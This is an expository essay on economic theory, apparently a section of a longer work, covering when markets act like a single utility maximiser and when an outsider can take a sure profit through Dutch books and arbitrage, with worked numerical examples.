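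A market whose demand depends on the distribution of income can still act like a single utility maximiser, as long as that distribution stays fixed. Preferences are scale-free (economists say "homothetic") if someone with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. Eisenberg proved in *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958) that if all traders have fixed incomes and suitable scale-free preferences, the community has a utility function, even if the traders' tastes differ.

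The proof is short if we work with costs. Let Eᵢ(p) be what trader i must spend to get one unit of utility. If she spends 90% of her budget on peppers and their price rises by 1%, Eᵢ rises by about 0.9%. Her budget share for peppers is thus the rate at which ln Eᵢ changes with the logarithm of the pepper price. The market's budget share is the average of the traders' budget shares, weighted by their shares of total income, sᵢ. So we can define an imaginary consumer by

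ln E = Σ sᵢ ln Eᵢ,

and she divides her money exactly as the market does at every price. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) states Eisenberg's result in this form. The argument needs the sᵢ to be constant. If they changed with prices, ln E would change for that reason too, and its slope would no longer be the market's budget share.

Take two traders who each receive half of all income. One spends 90% on peppers and the other 50%, and both spend the rest on mushrooms. Gorman's condition fails, because they spend an extra coin differently. But the market always spends 70% of its income on peppers, so it maximises

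0.7 ln(peppers) + 0.3 ln(mushrooms).

The traders have 200 coins between them, and peppers cost 4 coins each. One buys 22.5 peppers and the other buys 12.5, for a total of 35. The imaginary consumer would also buy 35 peppers, for 140 coins.

If income shares change, the market's utility function changes too. In the earlier example where the price of peppers rose and then returned to its starting level, the weight on peppers dropped from 0.7 to 0.674. Shares change easily because most people's incomes depend on the prices of what they sell. Traders whose income comes from the goods they own keep fixed shares at all prices only if each trader owns the same fraction of one good as of every other.

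A market may have a demand representative whose utility is a poor guide to anyone's welfare. In *Revealed preference and aggregation*, De Rock quotes Gorman's remark that a representative consumer may well be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable". *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison 1997) describes a community in which everybody has the same income and one price doubles. Compensating the actual consumers takes 56% more total income than compensating their representative would. Jerison shows that gaps this large can't arise if the representative has scale-free preferences.

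### A utility function fitted to one equilibrium

If traders have concave utility functions, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the last, every efficient equilibrium maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, Σλᵢuᵢ. The weights λᵢ are called Negishi weights, after the economist Takashi Negishi. Each trader's weight is 1 divided by the utility she would get from one more coin. An extra coin then adds the same amount to the weighted sum whoever receives it, so moving goods between traders can't raise the sum.

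With the logarithmic utilities used so far, a trader with wealth w gets utility 1/w from an extra coin, and her weight is simply w. The rich count for more because they began with more. Someone who knows the weights can calculate a utility for any total holdings X,

U(X) = the largest Σλᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) that the traders could reach by sharing out X,

and this is the fitted representative's utility function. For the 90% trader and the 50% trader with equal wealth, it is again 0.7 ln(peppers) + 0.3 ln(mushrooms), apart from a constant.

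The weights depend on who owns what, and a trade can change that. Suppose these two traders own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them, and an outsider offers 30 mushrooms for 10 peppers. The fitted representative would accept, since 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 1.3 is about +0.005. But if the traders kept their equal shares of wealth, the 50% trader would gain about 0.079 in utility and the 90% trader would lose about 0.069. She can veto the trade, so the other trader must compensate her. Raising her share of the wealth to about 54.5% leaves both slightly better off than before the trade. It also raises the market's weight on peppers from 0.7 to about 0.72, so the original utility function no longer describes the market.

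Chiappori and Ekeland discuss the same problem in families. If the weights stayed constant, a couple would behave like one person, and it wouldn't matter whether the state paid a benefit to the husband or the wife. But in general, the weights vary with prices and incomes.

Economists can test whether purchases come from a single utility maximiser, because such a buyer's demand is symmetric. If she is compensated for the lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of mushrooms changes her demand for peppers exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of peppers changes her demand for mushrooms. In the studies that Chiappori and Ekeland review, single people passed this test and families with several members clearly failed it. Couples passed a weaker test, which allows the balance between the two people to shift.

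The economist John Cochrane (2023) warns that people often confuse the theorem about weighted sums with aggregation theory, which has much stricter conditions for a representative who looks like an individual person. He also thinks the theorem's crucial assumption, that markets are complete, is false. Markets are complete when traders can buy a claim on every good in every possible circumstance. They could then insure each other against anything, and the same weights would apply whatever happened.

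If the traders also agree on the probability πₛ of each circumstance s, we can rearrange the weighted sum of their expected utilities:

Σᵢ λᵢ Σₛ πₛuᵢ(xᵢₛ) = Σₛ πₛ Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ(xᵢₛ).

If we maximise the inner sum on the right separately in each circumstance, we get Σₛ πₛU(Xₛ). The market's prices are then those at which a single expected-utility maximiser with the traders' beliefs would choose to hold everything. George Constantinides used this in 1982 to explain asset prices without a demand representative. When traders disagree about the probabilities, there is no common πₛ to take outside the inner sum.

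When traders can't insure against losses, market totals can mislead about their risk aversion even if they all agree. Suppose a recession cuts total income by 1%, and each trader's utility is the logarithm of her income. If everyone loses 1%, an extra coin becomes about 1% more valuable to each of them. If instead 2% of traders lose half their income, an extra coin becomes twice as valuable to them and no more valuable to anyone else, so its average value rises by 2%. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the traders were about twice as averse to risk as they are. Mankiw's *The Equity Premium and the Concentration of Aggregate Shocks* analyses such concentrated losses and concludes that nobody can estimate risk aversion from aggregate data alone.

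*Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* reports a similar failure in a simulated economy whose households can't fully insure themselves or freely adjust their working hours. The economy's totals can be explained as the choices of a single household only if that household's utility function is non-concave or keeps changing.

### Almost any pattern of demand

Eisenberg's theorem needs both fixed income shares and scale-free preferences. In the following example, only the income shares are fixed. Carol and Dan have 12 coins each. Carol values each of her first five peppers at three mushrooms, and any further peppers at very little. Dan has the same preferences with the goods reversed.

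| Prices | Carol buys | Dan buys | The market buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper 1, mushroom 2 | 5 peppers, 3.5 mushrooms | 2 peppers, 5 mushrooms | 7 peppers, 8.5 mushrooms |
| Pepper 2, mushroom 1 | 5 peppers, 2 mushrooms | 3.5 peppers, 5 mushrooms | 8.5 peppers, 7 mushrooms |

The market buys more peppers when peppers are expensive. At either set of prices, it could have bought the other basket for 22.5 of its 24 coins. A single utility maximiser who turned down the second basket at the first prices must prefer the first basket. By the same reasoning, she must also prefer the second, which is a contradiction. So no single utility function can explain both of the market's purchases, although Carol and Dan each have one. Their vetoes still protect them from a money pump.

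The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem takes this much further. It concerns excess demand, which is what traders want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. Let z(p) be any function that gives an amount for each good and meets three conditions:

1. It is continuous, so small price changes never make it jump.
2. Doubling every price changes nothing: z(tp) = z(p) for every positive t.
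3. What traders want to buy costs exactly as much as what they want to sell: p·z(p) = 0.

For any closed and bounded set of positive prices, there is an economy of ordinary utility maximisers, with no more traders than goods, whose excess demand equals z on that set.

Restricting the traders' preferences doesn't rule out much. Mantel showed in 1976 that any such z is still possible when all traders have scale-free preferences, provided their income shares can vary with prices. Brown (1997), in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, describes a companion result by Kirman and Koch. Even with fixed income shares and identical preferences, any such z is possible if the shares are unequal and the preferences needn't be scale-free.

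So the bare fact that every trader is consistent doesn't guarantee that a market has only one equilibrium, that prices will settle down, or that people will buy less of a good when its price rises. But the theorem is about what could happen, with traders whose preferences a mathematician has designed to produce z. It is also limited in scope:

- Wong (1997), in *Excess demand functions, equilibrium prices, and existence of equilibrium*, notes that the classic results fully characterise excess demand only on special sets of positive prices, and extends them to larger ones.
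- When there are fewer traders than goods, Chiappori and Ekeland report, excess demand has to meet further conditions.
- For traders with fixed money incomes, like Carol and Dan, a general proof took until 1997 and covers only a small neighbourhood of prices.

Total demand can also behave more regularly than individual demand when there are many buyers. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if everyone has the same preferences, and each higher income level has fewer people in it, total purchases move in the opposite direction to prices even when individual purchases don't. People's preferences differ in reality, but Chiappori and Ekeland report that British and French data on family spending give some support to the same pattern.

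### What individual incomes reveal

Brown and Matzkin (1996) argued in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* that whether data can contradict the theory of competitive equilibrium depends on what an observer can see. Many economists had taken the theorem to mean that no data ever could. An observer might see a series of equilibria, each with its own prices, total goods and individual incomes, but nobody observes excess demand at every possible price.

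Suppose we know the prices and market totals in the table, but not what Carol and Dan each bought. If both had 12 coins, the data fit the theory, as the table shows. But suppose Carol had 23 of the 24 coins on both occasions. Dan's one coin bought very little, so Carol got nearly all the goods. However we divide them, her basket on each occasion would have cost her at most 22.5 coins on the other. She could therefore have afforded each basket when she chose the other, which no utility function allows. We can refute the theory here only because we know the incomes. An observer who knew only the prices and totals could always suppose that the incomes were equal.

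Brown and Matzkin treat the general problem by writing down inequalities that must hold if every trader maximises utility within a budget and the purchases add up to the totals. These inequalities contain unknowns, such as each trader's purchases and utility levels. A general method can eliminate the unknowns, much as we can check whether ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution by testing b² − 4ac ≥ 0, without finding x. The method always finishes, but it can be too slow to use. To show that the theory is testable, however, they needed only one set of data that fits it and one that doesn't. They also derived explicit conditions for pairs of observations, though three or more observations can pass every pairwise test and still contradict the theory.

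Brown reports a result with Chris Shannon for economies with fixed income shares. If a finite set of data fits utility maximisation, it also fits an economy whose observed equilibria are stable and have no other equilibria close by. Such data therefore can't refute the claim that prices tend to return to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

### Why the average person doesn't exist

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask for something different from Gorman. They give all traders utility functions from one family, V(x; a), in which the number a might measure aversion to risk or patience. A representative must belong to the same family. With weights λᵢ that add up to 1, her utility from the average basket must equal the average of the traders' utilities:

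Σλᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σλᵢxᵢ; ā), for every possible allocation.

Suppose two equally weighted traders each have utility equal to the square root of the number of peppers they own. If both own 2 peppers, their average utility is about 1.41, and so is the utility of the average holding. If one owns 4 and the other none, their average utility is 1, but the average holding is still 2, so its utility is still about 1.41. The average utility can therefore differ from the utility of the average holding even when the traders have identical preferences.

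Jackson and Yariv prove that it holds only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), so that every extra pepper adds the same utility for everyone, however many they already have. Giving a trader more changes the average basket in proportion to her weight, so her utility has to change in exact proportion to the amount she is given. This condition excludes nearly every utility function economists use.

But these markets may still have a demand representative. If every trader maximises 0.7 ln(peppers) + 0.3 ln(mushrooms), the market as a whole does too, whatever their incomes. The equation still fails because it requires utility levels to match at every allocation, while a demand representative only has to buy the same goods as the traders do in total. Wentworth's readers found this paper and correctly saw that it rules out only utility functions of a restricted form. Gorman's older condition is closer to Wentworth's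 claim.

Jackson and Yariv also consider alternatives that everyone shares, such as a public park. The equation is then easier to satisfy, but most standard families still fail. Suppose two people with equal weight have constant relative risk aversion of 0.2 and 0.8, so their attitude to a gamble over a given percentage of a reward doesn't depend on the reward's size. The sum of their utilities has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 for a shared reward of 1 but only about 0.24 for a reward of 100. The pair therefore has a utility function for shared rewards, but not one with constant relative risk aversion.

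## When an outsider can take a sure profit from a market

A group of perfectly consistent people can lose money for certain. Suppose exactly one of three horses, Red, Blue and Green, will win a race, and three bettors judge their chances as follows:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Farid | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Grace | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Each bettor will pay up to the probability in the table for a ticket that pays 1 coin if a horse wins. An outsider sells Erin a Red ticket for 0.40, Farid a Blue ticket for 0.40 and Grace a Green ticket for 0.30. He collects 1.10 coins, pays 1 coin to whoever holds the winning ticket, and keeps 0.10 whichever horse wins. Nobody could have made a Dutch book against any one of the three alone, because each person's probabilities add up to 1.

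They could have kept the money by putting their 1.10 coins in a pot, paying the winner from it and sharing the rest. The profit comes from their disagreement, because if all three had held the same probabilities, they would have paid at most 1 coin in total for the three tickets. *The puzzle of the hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2009) examines a betting arrangement that seems to allow a Dutch book against a group with shared prior probabilities and a common interest, and shows that it doesn't work.

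### One theorem about bets and prices

In 1931, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti imagined a bookmaker who names a price for a ticket on each event and must buy or sell at that price, whichever the customer wants. He called the prices coherent if no customer can combine bets to guarantee a profit, and showed that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

For example, suppose the bookmaker charges 0.4 for a ticket on Red, 0.2 for one on Blue and 0.7 for one that pays if either wins. A customer buys the first two for 0.6 and sells the bookmaker the third for 0.7. If Red or Blue wins, one of his tickets pays the coin he owes. If Green wins, nobody owes anything, so he keeps 0.1 in every case. If the combined ticket cost less than the other two together, he would make the opposite trades. So the prices of the two separate tickets must add up to the price of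 the combined one, as probabilities do.

Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, state a version that doesn't require anyone to buy and sell at the same price. Write each bet that someone accepts as a list of gains and losses, one for each outcome. Erin's bet is (0.60, −0.40, −0.40), Farid's is (−0.40, 0.60, −0.40) and Grace's is (−0.30, −0.30, 0.70). Assume that the bets are small, so that accepting one doesn't change anyone's willingness to accept another. We can then scale them down and add them together. Exactly one of two things is true:

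- some combination of accepted bets loses money in every outcome, or
- some probabilities give every accepted bet an expected value of at least zero.

The two conditions can't both hold, because a combination whose average is at least zero can't be negative in every outcome. A separating-hyperplane argument shows that one of them must hold. Each bet can be represented as a point in space, with one coordinate for each outcome. The combinations of accepted bets form a cone with its tip at zero. If the cone doesn't enter the region where every coordinate is negative, a plane through zero can separate the cone from that region. The plane's equation has one coefficient for each outcome. None of these can be negative if the whole region is to lie on one side, so we can scale them to add up to 1 and read them as probabilities.

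The three bets on the horses add up to (−0.10, −0.10, −0.10). Probabilities that made them all fair would have to be at least 0.40 for Red, 0.40 for Blue and 0.30 for Green, which total more than 1. If Grace would pay only 0.20, the probabilities 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 would make all three bets fair and the sure profit would disappear. *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau, 2025) sets up the search as a pair of linear programs, one to find the probabilities and the other to find the arbitrage, which Excel's Solver tool can solve.

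If we replace tickets with shares, we get the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory* (Dybvig and Ross, 2003) states that a market has no arbitrage exactly when a positive linear pricing rule exists. The rule gives each possible circumstance a positive weight and values an asset by adding up its weighted payoffs. Finance theorists developed the theorem in the 1970s, but *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023) traces its central idea to de Finetti's 1931 bookmaker argument.

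Nau and McCardle show how it works with a company that is considering a new plant. A share on the stock market costs $20 and will be worth $36 after a good year or $12 after a bad one. Anyone can borrow or lend at 8%. The probability π of a good year that makes the share fairly priced satisfies

36π + 12(1 − π) = 20 × 1.08,

so π = 0.4. The company can buy a licence that lets it postpone its decision until it knows what kind of year it is. The licence will then be worth $67.68 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The company believes that the two are equally likely, which means the share earns 20% on average, so it discounts the licence's average payoff by 20% and values it at $28.20. But 2.82 shares, bought partly with a loan of $31.33, have exactly the same payoffs as the licence and cost only $25.07. Discounting at 8% and using π instead of the company's own probability gives this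 price directly. If the company would pay $28.20, anyone who can sell it an equivalent claim can buy the shares to cover it and make a sure $3.13.

De Finetti's condition is slightly weaker than the one in finance. Suppose a bookmaker gives away tickets on Green because he is certain Green will lose. His prices are coherent, since they match a probability of 0 for Green, but a customer who takes a free ticket might make money and can't lose any. The theorem in finance excludes this by requiring every possible outcome to have a probability above zero.

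The difference grows when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose some positive whole number n will come up, and the bookmaker gives away a ticket that pays 1/n coins. He is certain to lose something, but the loss can be arbitrarily small, and de Finetti's definition counts only losses with a positive minimum. The price of zero is justified only if each number has probability 0, even though some number is certain to come up. Maggis gives an example of this kind and shows that ordinary probabilities, which add up over infinite lists of outcomes, can't produce such prices.

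### What the probabilities in prices contain

The plant's owners thought a good year had probability 0.5, but the market's prices implied 0.4. Economists call the implied numbers risk-neutral probabilities, because someone who held them and cared only about average payoffs would find every price fair. They mix beliefs with the value of money in each outcome. If a trader thinks outcome s has probability pₛ, has wealth wₛ if it happens, and gets u′(wₛ) of utility from one more coin, her risk-neutral probability for it is

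πₛ = pₛu′(wₛ) / Σₜ pₜu′(wₜ).

Suppose a farmer will earn 50 coins in a wet year and 150 in a dry one. She thinks the two are equally likely, and her utility is the logarithm of her income. An extra coin is worth three times as much to her in a wet year, so her risk-neutral probability of a wet year is 0.75. She will pay up to 0.75 coins for a small ticket that pays 1 coin if the year is wet. A neighbour with a steady income who believes a wet year has probability 0.75 would bet the same way.

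When people can trade claims on every outcome, they buy and sell until their risk-neutral probabilities agree, even if their beliefs still differ. Kadane and Winkler, two statisticians who wanted to learn people's beliefs from their bets, called this result "startling and unreasonable". Nau and McCardle don't consider it a problem, because arbitrage depends only on what people will trade, and the risk-neutral probabilities contain all the information relevant to that. To find a sure profit, an outsider doesn't need to know whether a farmer fears rain because she expects it or because it would ruin her.

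### When the traders' probabilities overlap

A trader with incomplete preferences has a range of risk-neutral probabilities. If she won't pay more than 0.4 for a ticket on a wet year or sell one for less than 0.6, every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 fits her behaviour. In Nau and McCardle's market version of de Finetti's theorem, an outsider has no arbitrage exactly when at least one set of probabilities belongs to every trader's range. The proof puts all the traders' bets on a single list and applies de Finetti's original theorem to it. Probabilities that make every bet on the list at least fair also make each trader's own bets at least fair, so they belong to every trader's range.

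Suppose a second trader buys at 0.5 or less and sells at 0.7 or more. Her range overlaps with the first trader's between 0.5 and 0.6, so an outsider can sell to this market at 0.5 and buy from it at 0.6. The gap between the market's prices is therefore 0.1, while each trader alone leaves a gap of 0.2. If a third trader sold at 0.5, the overlap would narrow to a single point, and the market would have one price although none of its members does. If he sold at 0.45 instead, the three ranges would have no price in common, and an outsider could make a sure profit of 0.05 by buying from him and selling to the second trader.

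An outsider can sometimes make a sure profit from a group of traders even when the ranges of every two of them overlap. Erin and Farid can agree on 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, Erin and Grace on 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and Farid and Grace on 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. No outsider can make a sure profit from any two of them using these tickets, but he can from all three. With three outcomes, we never need to check more than three traders at once. By Helly's theorem in geometry, if every three of the ranges share a point, all of them share one.

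Nau and McCardle call the combined list of acceptable bets the market's representative agent. This agent is much weaker than a demand representative, since it covers only small trades at the traders' present holdings and may leave many pairs of options unranked. They think such incompleteness is normal for individuals as well as markets. If people's beliefs and preferences were complete, they argue, nearly every chance meeting between two people would set off a flurry of barter and gambling. They apply the same reasoning to games and arrive at correlated equilibrium, in which players' moves may depend on a shared signal.

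### From bets to goods

Nau and McCardle's third theorem applies the argument to goods, one of which is money. Each trader lists some exchanges that she would accept from her present position. Her list must be convex, meaning that she would also accept a half-and-half mixture of any two exchanges on it, and any exchange on it at a smaller scale. An arbitrage is a set of exchanges that takes money out of the market without putting any other good in or leaving any trader with a negative quantity of anything.

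No arbitrage exists if and only if we can find a price for each good, and marginal values for each trader, such that every exchange she accepts is worth at least zero at her marginal values and

1. money has a price of 1,
2. nobody's marginal value for a good is above its price, and
3. anyone who owns some of a good has a marginal value equal to its price.

Suppose Alice will sell a pepper for 2 coins and Bob will pay 3 for one. Alice owns peppers, so the price must equal her marginal value, which is at most 2. But the price also can't be below Bob's marginal value, which is at least 3. No price meets both requirements, and an outsider can make a coin on each pepper by buying from Alice and selling to Bob. If Bob would pay only 1.5, any price from 1.5 to 2 would work. If Alice had no peppers to sell, the outsider couldn't buy from her, and the third condition would no longer require the price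 to equal her marginal value.

One half of the proof covers the case where suitable prices exist. No trader can then accept an exchange that lowers the market value of her holdings, because prices match her marginal values for the goods she owns, and she can only receive more of the goods she doesn't own. So the market's total holdings can't lose value, and the outsider can't take out money without putting in goods worth at least as much.

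The other half uses linear programming. The outsider chooses how much of each acceptable exchange to carry out and tries to extract as much money as possible. Every such problem has a "dual", a second problem with an unknown for each constraint in the first, and the two have the same best value. When the outsider can extract nothing, the dual's solution contains the prices, which come from the constraint that he can't add to the market's goods. The constraint that nobody can end with less than zero of a good accounts for any gap between the good's price and its marginal value to someone who has none.

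The theorem doesn't require traders to have utility functions. Convex lists are enough, and the preferences behind them need not be complete or transitive, because the theorem covers only exchanges from the traders' present holdings. For example, the job candidate described earlier pays $20 for each swap around a circle of contracts. While he holds contract A, he would pay $20 to have C instead, and prices that put C $20 above A fit the theorem. Once he has C, B can be priced $20 above C, and once he has B, A can be priced $20 above B. No single swap is arbitrage, because each gives him a different contract from the one he held. After three swaps, however, he has his original contract and $60 less. To rule out losses over a series of trades, we have to know that no trader's own preferences run in a circle.

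### Removing peppers and mushrooms

Suppose Alice and Bob each own 50 peppers and 50 mushrooms. They have the same logarithmic utilities as before. Alice's weights are 2/3 on peppers and 1/3 on mushrooms, and Bob's are the reverse.

Alice would give up 2 mushrooms for a pepper, at least for small amounts, and Bob would give up 2 peppers for a mushroom. An outsider gives Alice 13.0 peppers for 18.5 mushrooms and Bob 13.0 mushrooms for 18.5 peppers.

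| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 50 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 100 peppers, 100 mushrooms |
| After | 63.0 peppers, 31.5 mushrooms | 31.5 peppers, 63.0 mushrooms | 94.5 peppers, 94.5 mushrooms |

Both are exactly as well off as before, and the outsider has 5.5 of each good. To make them strictly willing, he would have to leave each slightly more. If he had wanted only mushrooms, he could have taken about 10.7 of them and left all 100 peppers.

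The outsider can't take anything more. Both traders now value a pepper at one mushroom. If peppers and mushrooms cost 1 coin each, the cheapest basket that Alice likes as much as her original one costs 94.5 coins, which is what her present basket is worth. The same is true of Bob. Any totals that keep both traders as well off as they were originally must therefore be worth at least 189 coins, and the market's holdings are worth exactly that. So the outsider would have to put in at least as much value as he took out.

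If Alice and Bob had first traded with each other, swapping 16.7 of her mushrooms for 16.7 of his peppers, each would have been as well off as with 52.9 of each good, and the outsider would have made no profit. His profit is the gain they missed by not making that trade. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) proposed measuring such losses by the smallest fraction of the available resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are. For the original allocation, this fraction is about 0.945.

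An outsider can take goods from a group of traders without leaving any of them worse off only if their original allocation was inefficient. The traders could have rearranged their goods the same way among themselves, kept the ones the outsider took, and been better off.

The converse is also true if goods are divisible and small changes in a basket make only small changes in its utility. If an allocation is inefficient, some rearrangement makes at least one trader better off and nobody worse off. An outsider can carry out that rearrangement and keep a small part of what the trader gained.

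So Alice and Bob's loss is limited, because the outsider can take nothing more from them once they reach an efficient allocation, while the job candidate can go on paying forever. How soon a market reaches that point depends on how quickly the traders' marginal values change as they trade. If Erin, Farid and Grace care only about their average winnings, buying tickets never changes what they will pay, and the outsider can keep selling to them until someone runs out of coins.

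### Where the conditions fail

Trading costs can stop an outsider from exploiting an inefficient market. If each ticket costs him 0.04 coins to issue, his three sales bring in 0.98 coins after costs and he loses 0.02 coins, even though the bettors disagree as much as before. In the market for peppers and mushrooms, he would stop trading when the difference between Alice's and Bob's valuations no longer covered his costs, leaving some inefficiency in place.

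Sometimes an outsider can't take a sure profit because the necessary market doesn't exist. The farmer's risk-neutral probability of a wet year is 0.75. An umbrella maker with the same beliefs and utility function, whose income is 150 coins in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, has a risk-neutral probability of 0.25. If nobody can trade tickets on the weather, no outsider can profit from the difference. Someone who opened such a market could give each of them a steady 86.6 coins in exchange for their uncertain income, which they would like just as much, and keep 26.8 coins whatever the weather.

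When an event has no market, the other prices usually allow a range of prices for it. If a ticket on Red costs 0.40 and nobody quotes a price for Blue, any price for Blue from 0 to 0.60 is coherent. De Finetti proved the general result, which later authors call the fundamental theorem of prevision.

Separate markets can also have prices that contradict each other. Biagini, Doldi and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Arbitrage and the Value of Cooperation*, describe two traders who each have access to only one market. With no money down, the first can arrange to lose 5 coins if some event happens and gain 5 if it doesn't, which implies a probability of 1/2. The second can gain 10 coins if the same event happens and lose 2 if it doesn't, which implies 1/6. Neither has an arbitrage alone. But they can agree in advance that the second will pay the first 5 coins if the event happens, and the first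 will pay the second 2 coins if it doesn't:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| First trader | −5 + 5 = 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Second trader | 10 − 5 = 5 | −2 + 2 = 0 |

When prices in two markets contradict each other, two traders who can each invest in only one of the markets can cooperate so that neither can lose and one of them always gains. Biagini and colleagues prove that if one of the traders can invest in every market, such joint profits are possible only when that trader has an ordinary arbitrage of her own. Contradictory prices can therefore last only while nobody has access to both markets and the traders don't cooperate.

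Limits on credit can keep an outsider from taking a sure profit. Each of the three bettors, not knowing about the others, might insist that he set aside a full coin to guarantee their ticket. He would then need 3 coins, of which the bettors supply 1.10. His profit of 0.10 on the remaining 1.90 is a return of about 5.3%, so he would lose money if he had to pay more than that in interest to borrow the 1.90 until the race.

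Whether an outsider can take a sure profit also depends on how much the traders can owe. Suppose two people each have 100 coins and care only about average winnings. One thinks a wet year has probability 0.4, and the other thinks 0.6. If they could owe any amount, both would want to bet without limit at any price between 0.4 and 0.6, so no price could balance supply and demand. If they can't owe more than they have, they can bet everything at a price of 0.5. The first then has 200 coins in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, and the second has the reverse. Their probabilities still differ, but the outsider can't take a sure profit. The first trader would be willing to sell him more tickets on a wet year at 0.45, but would have nothing to pay him with in a wet year.

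Chichilnisky's *A Unified Perspective on Resource Allocation* (1999) defines a condition called limited arbitrage for markets with or without such limits. When debts are unlimited, the condition requires a set of prices at which every direction of trade that would keep raising some trader's utility has a positive cost. She proves, for a broad class of convex preferences, that a competitive equilibrium exists exactly when limited arbitrage holds. It does not hold for the two bettors with unlimited debts, because the only prices that meet the requirement for the first bettor imply a probability of 0.4, and the only prices that meet it for the second imply 0.6.

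When goods are indivisible, a market can offer an outsider no sure profit and still have no prices at which supply equals demand. Suppose Alice owns one pepper and one mushroom. Her recipe needs both, so she would sell the pair for 10 coins but has no use for either alone. Bob would pay 7 coins for a pepper, a mushroom, or both. An outsider can't profit, because buying anything from Alice costs at least 10 coins and Bob will pay at most 7. Yet no prices balance supply and demand. Bob would want to buy a pepper or a mushroom unless each cost at least 7 coins, and at those prices Alice would want to sell both, for at least 14.

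Nau and McCardle's theorem excludes this case by assuming convexity. If Alice would sell half of each good for 5 coins and Bob would pay 7 for the same two halves, the outsider could make 2 coins. If the goods can't be divided, the market has neither an arbitrage nor a set of prices. Indivisibility can also prevent an outsider from profiting from an inefficient allocation. If two collectors each own a single painting and prefer the other's, both would gain by swapping. An outsider could arrange the swap, but he couldn't keep anything for himself unless the collectors owned something else.

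### Efficiency among the undecided

When traders have incomplete preferences, many allocations may be efficient. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, considers people whose choices depend on circumstances, such as what they already own or their mood. He says someone prefers one basket to another only if they would rank it at least as high in all of these circumstances and strictly higher in at least one. Each basket is then consistent with a range of prices. If the traders' ranges overlap by more than a single point and change smoothly with their holdings, they will still overlap after a small change in who owns what, so every nearby allocation is also efficient.

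Suppose Alice and Bob share 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and each puts a weight of 1/2 on both goods. If both own some of each good, the allocation is efficient only if each has as many peppers as mushrooms. These allocations form a line, which has no area, on a map of all possible allocations. Now suppose neither can settle on a weight for peppers because any value from 1/3 to 2/3 seems reasonable. Someone with 50 of each good could then value a pepper at anything from half a mushroom to two mushrooms. About 43% of all possible allocations are now efficient, because in each of them some exchange rate falls within both traders' ranges.

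The allocation with 50 of each good for both is one of them. When Alice had a definite weight of 2/3 and Bob one of 1/3, an outsider could remove 5.5 of each good from it. When the pair are undecided, he can remove nothing, because they would recognise no gain from trade. Mandler points out that in some economies every allocation is efficient in this sense. Even where some allocations are inefficient, efficiency becomes a poor guide to policy. With enough indecision, an efficient allocation remains efficient when one person's consumption begins to harm another slightly, although economists would normally expect it to stop being so.

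## Traders with inconsistent preferences in competitive markets

The proof that a market never trades in a circle assumes that every trader has a utility function, but many people don't behave as if they had one. For example, someone who always plans to start saving next month changes his mind predictably, so a trader could sell him a savings plan now and charge him to cancel it later. Even if an outsider could money-pump each member of a market alone, whether he could pump the market as a whole depends largely on whether he has rivals.

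Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save his life. He values an apple at $10 million, but his mistake is harmless because competing sellers charge everyone the same price. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, his mistake will cost him a great deal.

### Three days of food

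Laibson's main example is a consumer called Naif, who has some food for each of three days. If he eats c₁, c₂ and c₃, his utility on day 1 is

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

but on day 2 it becomes

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day 1, Naif gives days 2 and 3 equal weight and expects to keep doing so. But when day 2 arrives, he gives it twice as much weight as day 3.

Naif starts with 3 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, and can trade only with an arbitrageur. On day 1, the arbitrageur offers him a more even split of food between days 2 and 3, which Naif likes exactly as much as what he has. On day 2, Naif wants to eat more that day, and the arbitrageur makes another offer that Naif, with his new preferences, likes exactly as much as what he has.

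| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

Naif ends up with less food on every day, and the arbitrageur ends up with about a third of a unit. To make Naif strictly prefer each trade, the arbitrageur would have to leave him slightly more food each time. Laibson calls this a Dutch book, although no bets are involved.

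Suppose that several sellers compete, and that each can exchange a unit of food for one day for a unit for another. The arbitrageur's first offer gives Naif 5.83 units for 6. A rival can offer him 5.9 and still make a profit, a third seller can offer 5.95, and so on until Naif gets the full 6. On day 1, he most prefers to divide the 6 units into 3, 1.5 and 1.5. He eats 3 and has 3 left on day 2, when competing sellers again let him trade one for one. He now chooses 2 units for day 2 and 1 for day 3, which returns him to his endowment of 3, 2 and 1.

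In a competitive market, Naif still reverses his own decision, but he buys and sells at the same prices, so the reversal costs him nothing. If prices are positive and don't change, and he never gives anything away, his final basket must cost as much as his endowment. He therefore can't end up with less of one good and no more of any other, because that basket would cost less.

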